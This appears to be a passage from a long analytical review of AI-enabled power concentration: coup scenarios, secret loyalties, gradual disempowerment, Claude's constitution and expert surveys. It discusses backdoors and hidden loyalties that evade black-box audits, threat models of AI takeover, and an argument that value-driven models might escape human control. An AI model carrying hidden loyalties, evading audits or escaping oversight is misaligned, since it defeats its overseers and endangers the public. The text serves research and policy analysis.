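Reeves does not start out wanting to rule. He takes control of the weapons because he doesn't trust the people who are supposed to control them, which is close to the reasoning behind the race with China. The argument therefore depends less on villains than it first seems to, and more on someone who has a great deal of unchecked power and a reason to think that others would use it worse.

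The proposed safeguards would interrupt the story at different points. If separate human teams had kept control of different stages of training, even after AI could do all the work, Reeves could not have changed the models alone. The developers could have trained their AI researchers to refuse to insert hidden loyalties. Independent auditors could have examined the models, along with the data and code used to train them. The army could have bought weapons from several suppliers that relied on different developers' AI, and required several officers to approve any large operation. Davidson and colleagues also advised against merging AI development into one project unless this was necessary to reduce other risks, because nobody would be capable of checking the work of a project far ahead of everyone else.

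A leader powerful enough to stage a coup may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accepted this but thought some safeguards would survive. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself. Many people might also seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so removing the opportunity could be enough to stop them. This answer is good for someone like Reeves but weaker for a determined head of state who already controls the police and has loyal supporters in the legislature.

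The historical claim that rulers depend on other people's cooperation is well supported, but the claim about AI is a forecast. It depends on armies handing over much of their force to machines, and the Reeves story also depends on one project having a very large lead. If several developers had similarly capable AI, auditors could use one company's AI to examine another's, and Reeves would probably be caught. Davidson and colleagues thought that having several developers would lower the risk but still leave a serious one.

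They also did not assume that developers had solved misalignment. A coup could succeed with AI systems that later turned on its leader, much as in Friederich's third scenario.

### How close anyone is to a secret loyalty

When Banerjee and Aarne surveyed hidden tampering with AI in *AI Integrity* (2026), only crude kinds existed. An attacker can give a model a political slant, which ordinary tests find fairly easily, or plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. Reeves needed a more sophisticated kind, which would make systems work for him in any situation, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models were not intelligent or independent enough for this and did not understand their own situation well enough, but thought this might change soon.

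The best experimental evidence suggests that even a narrow secret loyalty is hard to detect from outside a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that testers who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data caught it. This supports giving auditors access to training data, which requires the developer's cooperation.

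In Banerjee and Aarne's main example, a scenario set in 2028, Chinese intelligence corrupts an AI system that writes much of America's software, and the developer takes nine months to notice. Forethought worried mainly about the head of the developer. The two threats call for different defences, because a chief executive has every reason to keep foreign spies out, but a security team can do little to stop the chief executive it reports to. Davidson and colleagues therefore wanted security that would work even against a company's most senior staff.

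### Whether a human victor would be worse than an AI

Three months before *AI-Enabled Coups* came out, Davidson wrote the Forethought note in which he leaned towards thinking human takeover would be worse than AI takeover. The comparison depends heavily on how far the values of those that seize power differ from the average.

Suppose that values can be scored, with the average person at 0, and that people and AI systems seize power only if they score below −2. The scores follow bell curves. AI systems have better values on average, but nobody knows much about what future systems will want, so their scores are spread more widely:

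| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those that seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 1 | 2 | −2.9 |
| People, if they vary less than AI systems | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
| People, if they vary as much as AI systems | 0 | 2 | −3.1 |

In the first two rows, AI systems have better values than people on average, but the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the people who do. This is because AI systems vary more than people, so those below the cut-off can have much worse values. Learning that a takeover has happened should therefore lower one's estimate of an AI system's values more than of a person's. In the third row, people vary as much as AI systems, and the people who seize power have worse values than the AI systems that do.

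Davidson drew a similar graph with invented curves and then gave reasons to doubt it. People might vary a great deal at the bad end, and he thought a cut-off based on values was not quite the right model. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI with generous goals but no such restraint might take over to achieve them. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to values, a takeover would give no evidence about the victors' values, which would average 1 for AI systems and 0 for people.

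Replying to the Forethought note on LessWrong, Hubinger thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, and he expected that more reinforcement learning would make alignment harder. Another reader made Bostrom's point that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what an AI would do once it could take over.

Others thought a human victor would at least keep people alive, because most of what people want beyond food and comfort involves other people, even if only to be feared by them. Unlike extinction, a tyranny would also leave survivors who may one day escape it. One reader replied that past conquerors spared people because they needed followers, and that a ruler with AI companions and AI workers would need nobody. Another pointed out that few tyrants care much what happens in other galaxies, so most of a future that spread through space might still go well.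 A critic answered that someone who craved power would want those galaxies' resources too.

The point about extinction is the best reason to think human takeover would be less bad, because it depends only on the ruler leaving some people alive and the regime possibly ending one day, not on a guess about the ruler's personality. AI makes the regime's end less certain, since AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies.

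Whether human takeover would be worse than AI takeover matters less for research priorities than the attention to the question suggests. Someone who thought human takeover was half as bad but three times as likely should still worry about it more. Audits for hidden goals also help against both, whether a person planted the goals or they arose by accident.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argued that most people could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In this scenario, companies replace workers because AI does the work better or more cheaply. The companies grow richer and use some of their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes from people. They then have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and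 content, and people who are no longer needed can't gain much by going on strike.

AI could also give governments more influence over what people believe, making it harder for people to organise against any of this. These changes don't require an AI system to scheme or anyone to break a law. A manager who keeps human accountants while competitors switch to AI will lose customers, so even managers who dislike the trend will add to it. Grace's businessman Bob was in the same position when he bought an AI strategist to save his company.

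Davidson and colleagues also described part of this mechanism, comparing it to the way countries that live on oil money can ignore their citizens. They saw it as a condition that would make a coup easier, while Kulveit and colleagues thought it could itself be the catastrophe, even if no coup followed.

The remedies also differ. Audits and rules about who commands the army do little against a process in which everyone follows the rules. Competition between AI developers makes a coup harder because no single person has an overwhelming advantage, but it also pushes companies to replace people. Someone worried about both dangers therefore can't simply ask for power over AI to be spread as widely as possible.

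*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The argument does depend on that assumption, because people would keep some bargaining power if AI stopped improving while they were still better at a tenth of all jobs. A slow process would also give voters time to react, which a coup would not, though their votes would have the most influence early on, before the harm was obvious.

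### From a specialist worry to a recommended career

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that steers many people into AI safety work, had taken up the concern. Its *Extreme power concentration* called the problem one of the most pressing in the world. It combined the fears of a sudden seizure of power and of economic change, and added that people might be unable to tell what was happening, a danger it described as less well studied.

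In its main scenario, the US government puts all AI development under a council. A company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger get persuasive arguments in its favour. By 2035 Apex's executives and their partners could take control openly, but they have no need for a coup because every important decision already goes their way.

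80,000 Hours also considered whether one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world, a route to power it called speculative. A company that started with 1% of world output and doubled it every year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would account for more than 99% after 14 years. But no company earned even 1% of world output at the time. One that kept doubling would soon run short of energy and materials, and governments would probably tax it or break it up.

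The profile helps show how far priorities had changed. 80,000 Hours still ranked AI takeover first among the world's problems. It knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI-enabled concentration of power, not all of them full time, and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It advised most readers to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

Research on concentrated power could backfire. A detailed account of how to take over a country might prompt someone to try it. If people believed that everyone else was trying to seize power, some might try to seize it first, much as countries do in an arms race. Rules that let officials restrain AI companies could also make it easier for those officials to take power.

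Amodei's essay brought the subject to a much larger audience a few months later. He was an unusual person to raise it, since he runs one of the companies that might become too powerful. He wrote that people should probably worry substantially more about states and large organisations using AI to seize power than about small groups using it for destruction. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, in that order.

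Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei's warning that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He thought these companies mainly lacked a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could control them, because its purpose is to protect shareholders. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability.

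Amodei ranked the actors he worried about differently from Forethought, which put AI project leaders alongside heads of state and military officials. His ranking suits his company, which sells AI to the American government and competes with Chinese developers. But he also had serious reasons for it, since China already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance system, while an AI company would have to build the equivalent in secret. The passage about companies deserves more weight than the rest, because he had no commercial reason to include it.

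Amodei also saw the conflict in his own advice. He wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI to resist autocracies, but he worried that a handful of people might then be able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He proposed banning the use of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and handling autonomous weapons with great care. This doesn't resolve the hardest case, which is how a democracy could keep a drone army for defense without the risk of someone using it to seize power.

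### Who should have access

The usual defence against misuse is to keep dangerous AI away from most people. Each restriction makes an attack by an outsider less likely, but it also gives the people who still have access a larger advantage over everyone else. This tradeoff gets worse as models become more capable, because the abilities companies have most reason to withhold are often those that would help someone seize power.

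A single developer with no rivals would be the extreme case. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this could reduce several other dangers, because the developer would face no competitive pressure to skip safety tests and terrorists would have fewer places to look for help with a biological weapon. But the struggle to become that single developer might be more dangerous than the competition it replaced, since the losers would lose everything.

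Davidson and colleagues argued that how widely an AI ability should be shared depends on the ability. Nearly everyone should have AI that is good at political and business strategy, because it is dangerous mainly when only one faction has it. People who defend important networks should get hacking abilities first, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. AI that designs weapons should stay restricted, but several branches of government should oversee it.

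Requiring several people to approve each use of an AI system is different from letting each of them use it freely. Suppose each of five officials has an independent 5% chance of wanting to abuse a dangerous AI. If one of them controls it, the chance of abuse is 5%. If all five can use it freely, the chance that at least one abuses it is about 23%, although the others could use their own access to fight back. If every use needs three officials' approval, the chance that at least three want to abuse it is about 0.1%.

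In theory, shared control therefore reduces both misuse and concentrated power, but the 0.1% figure holds only if the officials are independent. If one president appoints all five for their loyalty, the chance may be close to 5% again. Shared control is also slow, and people in a race or a war will have strong reasons to drop it.

### Asking the model to refuse

AI could let people seize power without the human cooperation they once needed, but AI systems might replace some of the check that cooperation provided by refusing to help. Anthropic tried to create such a check with the latest version of the constitution it uses in training, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, had broken the classic misalignment argument into six premises in 2021. Karnofsky, who had listed misuse before accidents in 2016, also contributed.

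Under Claude's constitution, Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. Just as a soldier can refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether anyone can hold them to account. By these tests, it is legitimate for a company to win customers with a better product, but not to hide its product's dangers from regulators or for anyone to insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system.

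The most flagrant cases fall under an absolute prohibition, and Claude has to use its judgment about the rest. If it is persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone is manipulating it. Claude should refuse to help with a coup, but the prohibition covers only its own actions and doesn't require it to stop one.

Soldiers decide separately whether to obey a general, so some will and others won't. A million copies of Claude in their place would tend to decide alike. If the training works, the general won't find even a small minority willing to obey, which would be a better safeguard than a human army. But an argument or trick that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others.

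Many developers would rather rely on human oversight of AI than on the AI's character. In *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, contrasted Anthropic's document with OpenAI's Model Spec, a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. Such rules make oversight easier because an outsider can check whether a model followed them and see who had the authority to set them, while a judgment about legitimacy is much harder to check.

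Some readers of *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on LessWrong, thought values of any kind made a model more dangerous. A model that cares about the greater good may decide that it has to escape human control to achieve it, while one that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. One reader added that developers of an obedient model can treat any refusal to cooperate as a warning that something has gone wrong, but if a model is supposed to refuse sometimes, a refusal could also mean that its training worked.

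The constitution tries to avoid this problem by separating refusal from resistance. Claude may decline to help Anthropic, but it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to prevent something much worse. This keeps it possible to correct a model with bad values. It also means Claude's character protects people mainly against those who have to ask Claude for help. Someone who controls training can change that character, as Leike had acknowledged. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) raised a related objection in the online magazine Lawfare, that Anthropic's talk of constitutions and virtue could obscure who holds the power to shape the model's behaviour.

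Claude's character could still protect the training process if AI systems do most of the work. Reeves needed AI systems to build his secret loyalty. If they had refused, as Davidson and colleagues recommend AI systems should, he would have had to find willing humans or do the work himself. This protection has to be in place before the humans leave, and it works only if nobody has already tampered with the AI systems doing the research. Character and oversight therefore depend on each other, since people have to check that the models still have the character that makes them refuse bad orders.

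Researchers have begun to measure whether models would reliably refuse to help people concentrate power. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether the help depends on the user's nationality or language. It also describes an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that eight models, including models from American developers, generally favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable towards authoritarian figures when addressed in Mandarin. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the models would help with a coup, but a safeguard that depends on a model's values should not weaken when the user switches languages.

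## What surveys show about who changed their minds

In one survey from early 2026, most of the safety leaders who responded wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. There is little sign that most machine learning researchers, a much larger group, ever considered misaligned AI the main risk. Nearly all of these surveys asked each person only once, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

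### Safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, its organisers asked attendees whether the field should direct more or less of its resources to each of several dangers. Attendees answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers.

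AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less effort. If all 59 answered the question, the average would have been zero had eight people given a neutral answer instead of "less".

The average also obscured a difference between respondents who expected AGI sooner and those who expected it later. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. This may be because people who expect AGI soon see little time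 left to fix alignment. But each group was small, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

These people were still very worried. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

The question covered every cause, so nobody can divide the 25% between AI takeover and human takeover. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One respondent would not count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A permanent dictatorship is especially hard to classify, because almost everyone would lose power but the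 ruler would be human.

The organisers also asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, and let each person choose up to three of 14. Advocacy, policy, corporate campaigning and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. People who fear misaligned AI may also want political action, so the ranking doesn't show that respondents had stopped worrying about it. One respondent wanted much more effort on slowing or pausing AI, because every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile.

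The philosopher William MacAskill ran a separate poll at the summit, which 16 people answered. They ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. Concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risk came fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably self-selected.

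MacAskill reported Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person ranks it. An area can come first under this method even if most people preferred another. Suppose nine of the 16 people ranked misaligned AI first and concentrated power second, while the other seven ranked concentrated power first and misaligned AI fourth. With eight points for first place, seven for second and so on, concentrated power would win by 119 points to 107. Its first place in such a small poll therefore shows that it had broad support, but not that most people thought it mattered more than misalignment.

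Both polls suggest that safety leaders' concern had shifted more towards concentrated power than towards misuse by terrorists or criminals. Biological risk came fifth in MacAskill's poll, and one respondent to the organisers' survey wanted the field to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security officials would probably deal with it in the near term. The same respondent thought those officials were themselves a likely source of authoritarian risk.

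### More spending on a danger does not mean it ranks first

In one poll, the organisers asked about changes to existing spending, and in the other, MacAskill asked where one more person should go. Neither asked which danger was worst, and the answers to their questions depend on how many people already work on each problem as well as on how serious it is.

Suppose 100 researchers work on misalignment and five on concentrated power, and each doubling of either group brings the same amount of progress on its problem. Someone who thinks progress on misalignment is twice as valuable would want 70 people on misalignment and 35 on concentrated power. That person would answer "less" for misaligned AI and "more" for human takeover while still believing misaligned AI is the bigger problem.

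These numbers are invented, but few people actually worked on concentrated power, and MacAskill thought that misalignment still received far more money and labour. One respondent said that all the dangers deserved much more support and that their answers mostly reflected which ones were most neglected. Another chose "more" for human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

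Respondents may also have interpreted the question in different ways. One critic of the survey guessed that some had voted for more of nearly everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and so had to cut something. Misaligned AI is the obvious place to cut because it already gets the most money. If many respondents reasoned this way, the −0.14 is very weak evidence of how dangerous they thought misaligned AI was.

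### Whether the summit chose its own result

The same critic's more serious complaint was that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a certain set of ideas, put memos by some of that group's best-known members on the reading list, and then polled the readers. Several widely read memos argued for giving more priority to AI-enabled human takeover. The critic also objected that the organisers presented the answers as the views of "leaders and key thinkers" in the field, and guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

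An organiser accepted that some memos and talks had promoted this concern and had probably influenced some people. But soon after the memos went online, the organisers began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did very well, while some that the organisers had featured from the start did less well. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have complete data on this.

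This answers the complaint about reading fairly well but does not address the one about invitations. The critic's point was that the organisers had chosen attendees who would like it, and the votes show only what those attendees liked.

The organiser, discussing invitations, thought the description of the group was fair because the event was about existential risk. Another commenter replied that plenty of people who care about existential risk belong to other groups, and named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning, researchers who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic. An attendee thought two or three of these five were decently represented.

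Among the people missing from the summit survey, those who want AI development to pause would probably have given misaligned AI a higher score, while many academics might have given it a lower one. The survey is good evidence that one influential network wanted more work on human takeover, but much weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole.

### Machine learning researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a much broader group in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They paid people who had recently published at six leading venues $50 each to take part, and 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%. The team showed 1,345 of them eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most people:

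| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The two misalignment scenarios ranked lower. When Grace and colleagues ordered the list by "extreme" concern alone, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing humans' role in decisions came tenth. So in 2023 these researchers already worried more about misuse and authoritarian control than about misalignment.

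Many respondents still took misalignment seriously. Grace and colleagues asked some of them for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 51% put it at 10% or more. The team noted that "concern" could reflect how likely a scenario seemed, how bad it would be, or both. A respondent could therefore be more concerned about false information because it is nearly certain, while giving a one-in-ten chance to something far worse.

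Some of the same team had asked similar questions in 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Respondents also gave more importance in 2022 than in 2016 to the problem that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Machine learning researchers seem to have been taking misalignment more seriously while some safety researchers were losing confidence in the classic story about it. But different people answered each survey, so individuals may not have changed their minds.

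A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), appears to show much less worry about catastrophe. It was published in March 2026, but the team collected the answers in June and July 2024, before the blackmail tests of 2025 and before Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, including researchers who apply AI in other sciences. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

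The most useful question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left people to answer in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| "Misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
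| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Malicious use was the most common concern, but only about one answer in ten mentioned it. Few answers mentioned concentrated power or misalignment, which came up almost equally often.

The order depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Its example of existential risk, a rogue AI taking over and causing human extinction, also fits the category of alignment and control. Together, existential risk and alignment and control make up at most 7.4% of answers. Technology companies (2.1%) and the profit motive (3.2%) were also separate categories, and adding them to power concentration would give up to 9.2%. The line between malicious and incorrect use was also blurred. One respondent warned that AI could be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice, but the team filed the answer under incorrect use.

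O'Donovan and colleagues presented the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers. The figure shows that few AI researchers named extinction first, but someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could still name misinformation as their greatest worry, perhaps because they see it every day.

In October 2023, 51% of one group gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophic loss of control. In July 2024, only 3.4% of another group named existential risk. Most of that gap probably comes from the questions, since the first survey asked for a probability and the second let people name only one worry, so the two results don't show that fear of catastrophe collapsed in those nine months.

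Expectations about AGI made some difference, since people who don't expect superhuman AI have little reason to fear that it will escape control. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The summit survey found a similar link between expecting AGI soon and wanting more work on misaligned AI.

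### Specialists in AI risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The team used the Delphi method, which tries to reduce misunderstandings and pressure to conform. In September 2025, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered and why, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

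For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was by 2030. An expert who gave 20 points to catastrophic harm, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial and 20 to minor would produce an average severity of 3.5. These five risks had the highest averages if governments and organisations took no new precautions against AI:

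| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

This result favors misuse, races and concentrated power over misalignment less clearly than it may first appear, because "dangerous capabilities" does not fit neatly under either misuse or misalignment. The category covers an AI's ability to deceive people, design weapons, attack computers or copy itself. These abilities could cause mass harm through human misuse, an AI pursuing its own goals, or an accident. Saeri and colleagues put harms that require someone to use AI as a weapon in a separate category, weapons and cyberattacks, though they acknowledged that it overlaps with dangerous capabilities.

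AI pursuing its own goals was a separate risk and missed the top five. But the experts estimated that cost-effective precautions would cut its chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. The 17% figure is roughly the same as for competitive dynamics and higher than for false information. A ranking by chance of catastrophe would therefore have put misalignment above at least one of the top five.

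The averages are also too close to support a firm ranking, with only 0.05 points between first place and fifth. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so different people rated different risks. 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals, and 80 in power centralisation. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by also letting every expert choose three top concerns from the whole list. No risk came close to a majority, but weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%.

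The definitions make it harder to apply these results to existential risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. Power centralisation included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting anyone to seize a country. The five-year limit probably lowered the rating for misalignment. Many people who fear AI takeover expect it to require AI at least as capable as AGI, and only 22% of the safety leaders at the summit gave AGI an even chance or better of arriving by 2030.

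### Security and foreign policy experts

Between April and July 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. As might be expected of people in this field, 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats to the country from advanced AI.

Even so, their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found that only about one in four respondents put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Many respondents must therefore have thought that AI could escape control without causing a global catastrophe. They could also put misuse first without being confident that AI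 would stay under human control.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report on a Council on Foreign Relations survey of foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Almost 70% of the experts expected leading AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states. One of their main fears was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to regulate them.

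The foreign policy experts were divided on whether AI itself would be concentrated. According to Brandt and Segal, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced systems, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other actors could. Influence over governments is also a much weaker form of power than the coups Forethought described. These answers support a general worry about powerful AI companies, but they don't show that foreign policy experts expect a human takeover.

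### Why the results do not form a trend

Putting the surveys in date order does not produce a history of opinion, because respondents had to do something different each time:

| Respondents | When they answered | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Rate concern about eleven scenarios over thirty years |
| AI researchers more broadly (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June and July 2024 | Name one greatest worry |
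| AI risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | September to November 2025 | Estimate harm by 2030 |
| Safety leaders at the summit | February 2026 | Say where resources should increase or fall |
| US security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April to July 2026 | Choose the top threats to the United States |

The survey of safety researchers in August 2020 doesn't provide a starting point either, because it had no separate category for concentrated power.

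Even if a survey asked the same field the same question every year, the results could shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in a field consider misalignment the greatest danger. If another 100 people join, attracted by newer concerns, and 30 of them rank misalignment first, the share falls from 60% to 45%. AI safety has grown a great deal since 2020, so newcomers could account for some of the apparent shift.

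To distinguish people who changed their minds from newcomers who already held the view, researchers have to question the same people more than once. Saeri and colleagues did this, but over about three months and after showing the experts one another's answers, so any revisions mostly reflect discussion within the study. The 2020 survey asked people how their views had changed since they entered the field, but their answers relied on memory and covered only one scenario.

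The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closer to showing who changed their minds. In June 2026, the institute reported the first new answers from its panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public to a question from the summer of 2025. That round covered AI's progress and its overall effect on society, so it could not show whether anyone had moved from fearing misaligned AI to fearing the people who control it. A panel of this kind could reveal such a shift if its members divided the chance of catastrophe among the same causes every year, including human takeover.

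## Whether politics and funding moved the concern

Surveys show what safety researchers worried about, but not why. Their interest in concentrated power grew at a time when there were several public fights over who controls AI and donors were giving the field much more money. Some of those events were evidence about the danger, but others may only have made it easier to imagine or more rewarding to study.

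### Reasons and other causes

Michelle Hutchinson tried to separate the two in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 May 2026. Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. In Hutchinson's experience, they had mostly tried to prevent human extinction ten years earlier, but many now worked on dangers they did not expect to kill everyone, such as extreme concentration of power. This confused her because extinction is permanent, while most attempts to shape the distant future fail, often within years.

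Hutchinson asked people what had caused the change, and some of their answers would justify it. Alignment had turned out to be more promising than some people expected, and with more people working on it, one more person might add less. AI was also improving at a speed that might give a few ambitious people enough time to plan to take control of it, but governments too little time to adapt. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to plan, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. She also thought the American government was in a worse state than people might have expected at this stage of AI development. It seemed unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

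Other factors might explain the change without justifying it. The fight over OpenAI's board had made the pursuit of power in AI companies vivid, even to people who had expected it in theory. American politics had become more tribal, so protecting democracy felt more urgent. AI safety had also gained allies who cared little about the distant future and found concentrated power more plausible than extinction, which gave researchers a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise concentrated power. In her own case, Hutchinson worried most that she was deferring to the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it.

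When researchers defer to one another, weak evidence can look strong. If forty researchers worry about concentrated power, but thirty-six of them took the view from the other four, a newcomer has only four independent opinions to weigh.

People who replied to the post suggested explanations other than news or pressure. One had started with a simple story about an all-powerful AI, added other dangers after thinking in more detail, and assumed the community had done the same. Tobias Häberli agreed that priorities had shifted over the past two years, but thought effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction just before that. He remembered more discussion of good futures a decade ago. If he is right, part of the shift is a return to an older, broader set of concerns, which fits with Karnofsky listing misuse before accidents in 2016.

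MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, argued that AI safety had never really been about extinction. He reasoned that an AI that took power would still spread through space, and would probably leave some humans alive because they would need so little of what it had. He estimated that all of current civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. On this view, AI takeover and human takeover are both disputes about who guides the future. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that an event by then would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation.

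Someone who accepts this has a reason to care more about concentrated power even if nothing in the news has changed. But one commenter thought there were strong arguments that an AI takeover would most likely end in extinction. MacAskill also accepted that his second figure would be lower if it covered only changes with predictable effects, which are the only ones anyone can plan for.

### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

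On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

OpenAI had presented this board as a safeguard that would put the non-profit's mission ahead of profit. One could reasonably infer that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may mean little if the staff and investors side with him. It is harder to conclude that any board would have failed, since this one gave the staff very little explanation. The staff could overrule the directors because the company was worth little without its employees. If AI systems had been doing the research, as in the Reeves scenario, neither side would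 have needed the staff's support.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October the business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. This is evidence that commercial pressure can weaken a founding promise, but also that state officials can limit the damage. Both episodes mostly exposed an existing weakness, so people who had never trusted the board learned little from them.

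### The renamed institutes

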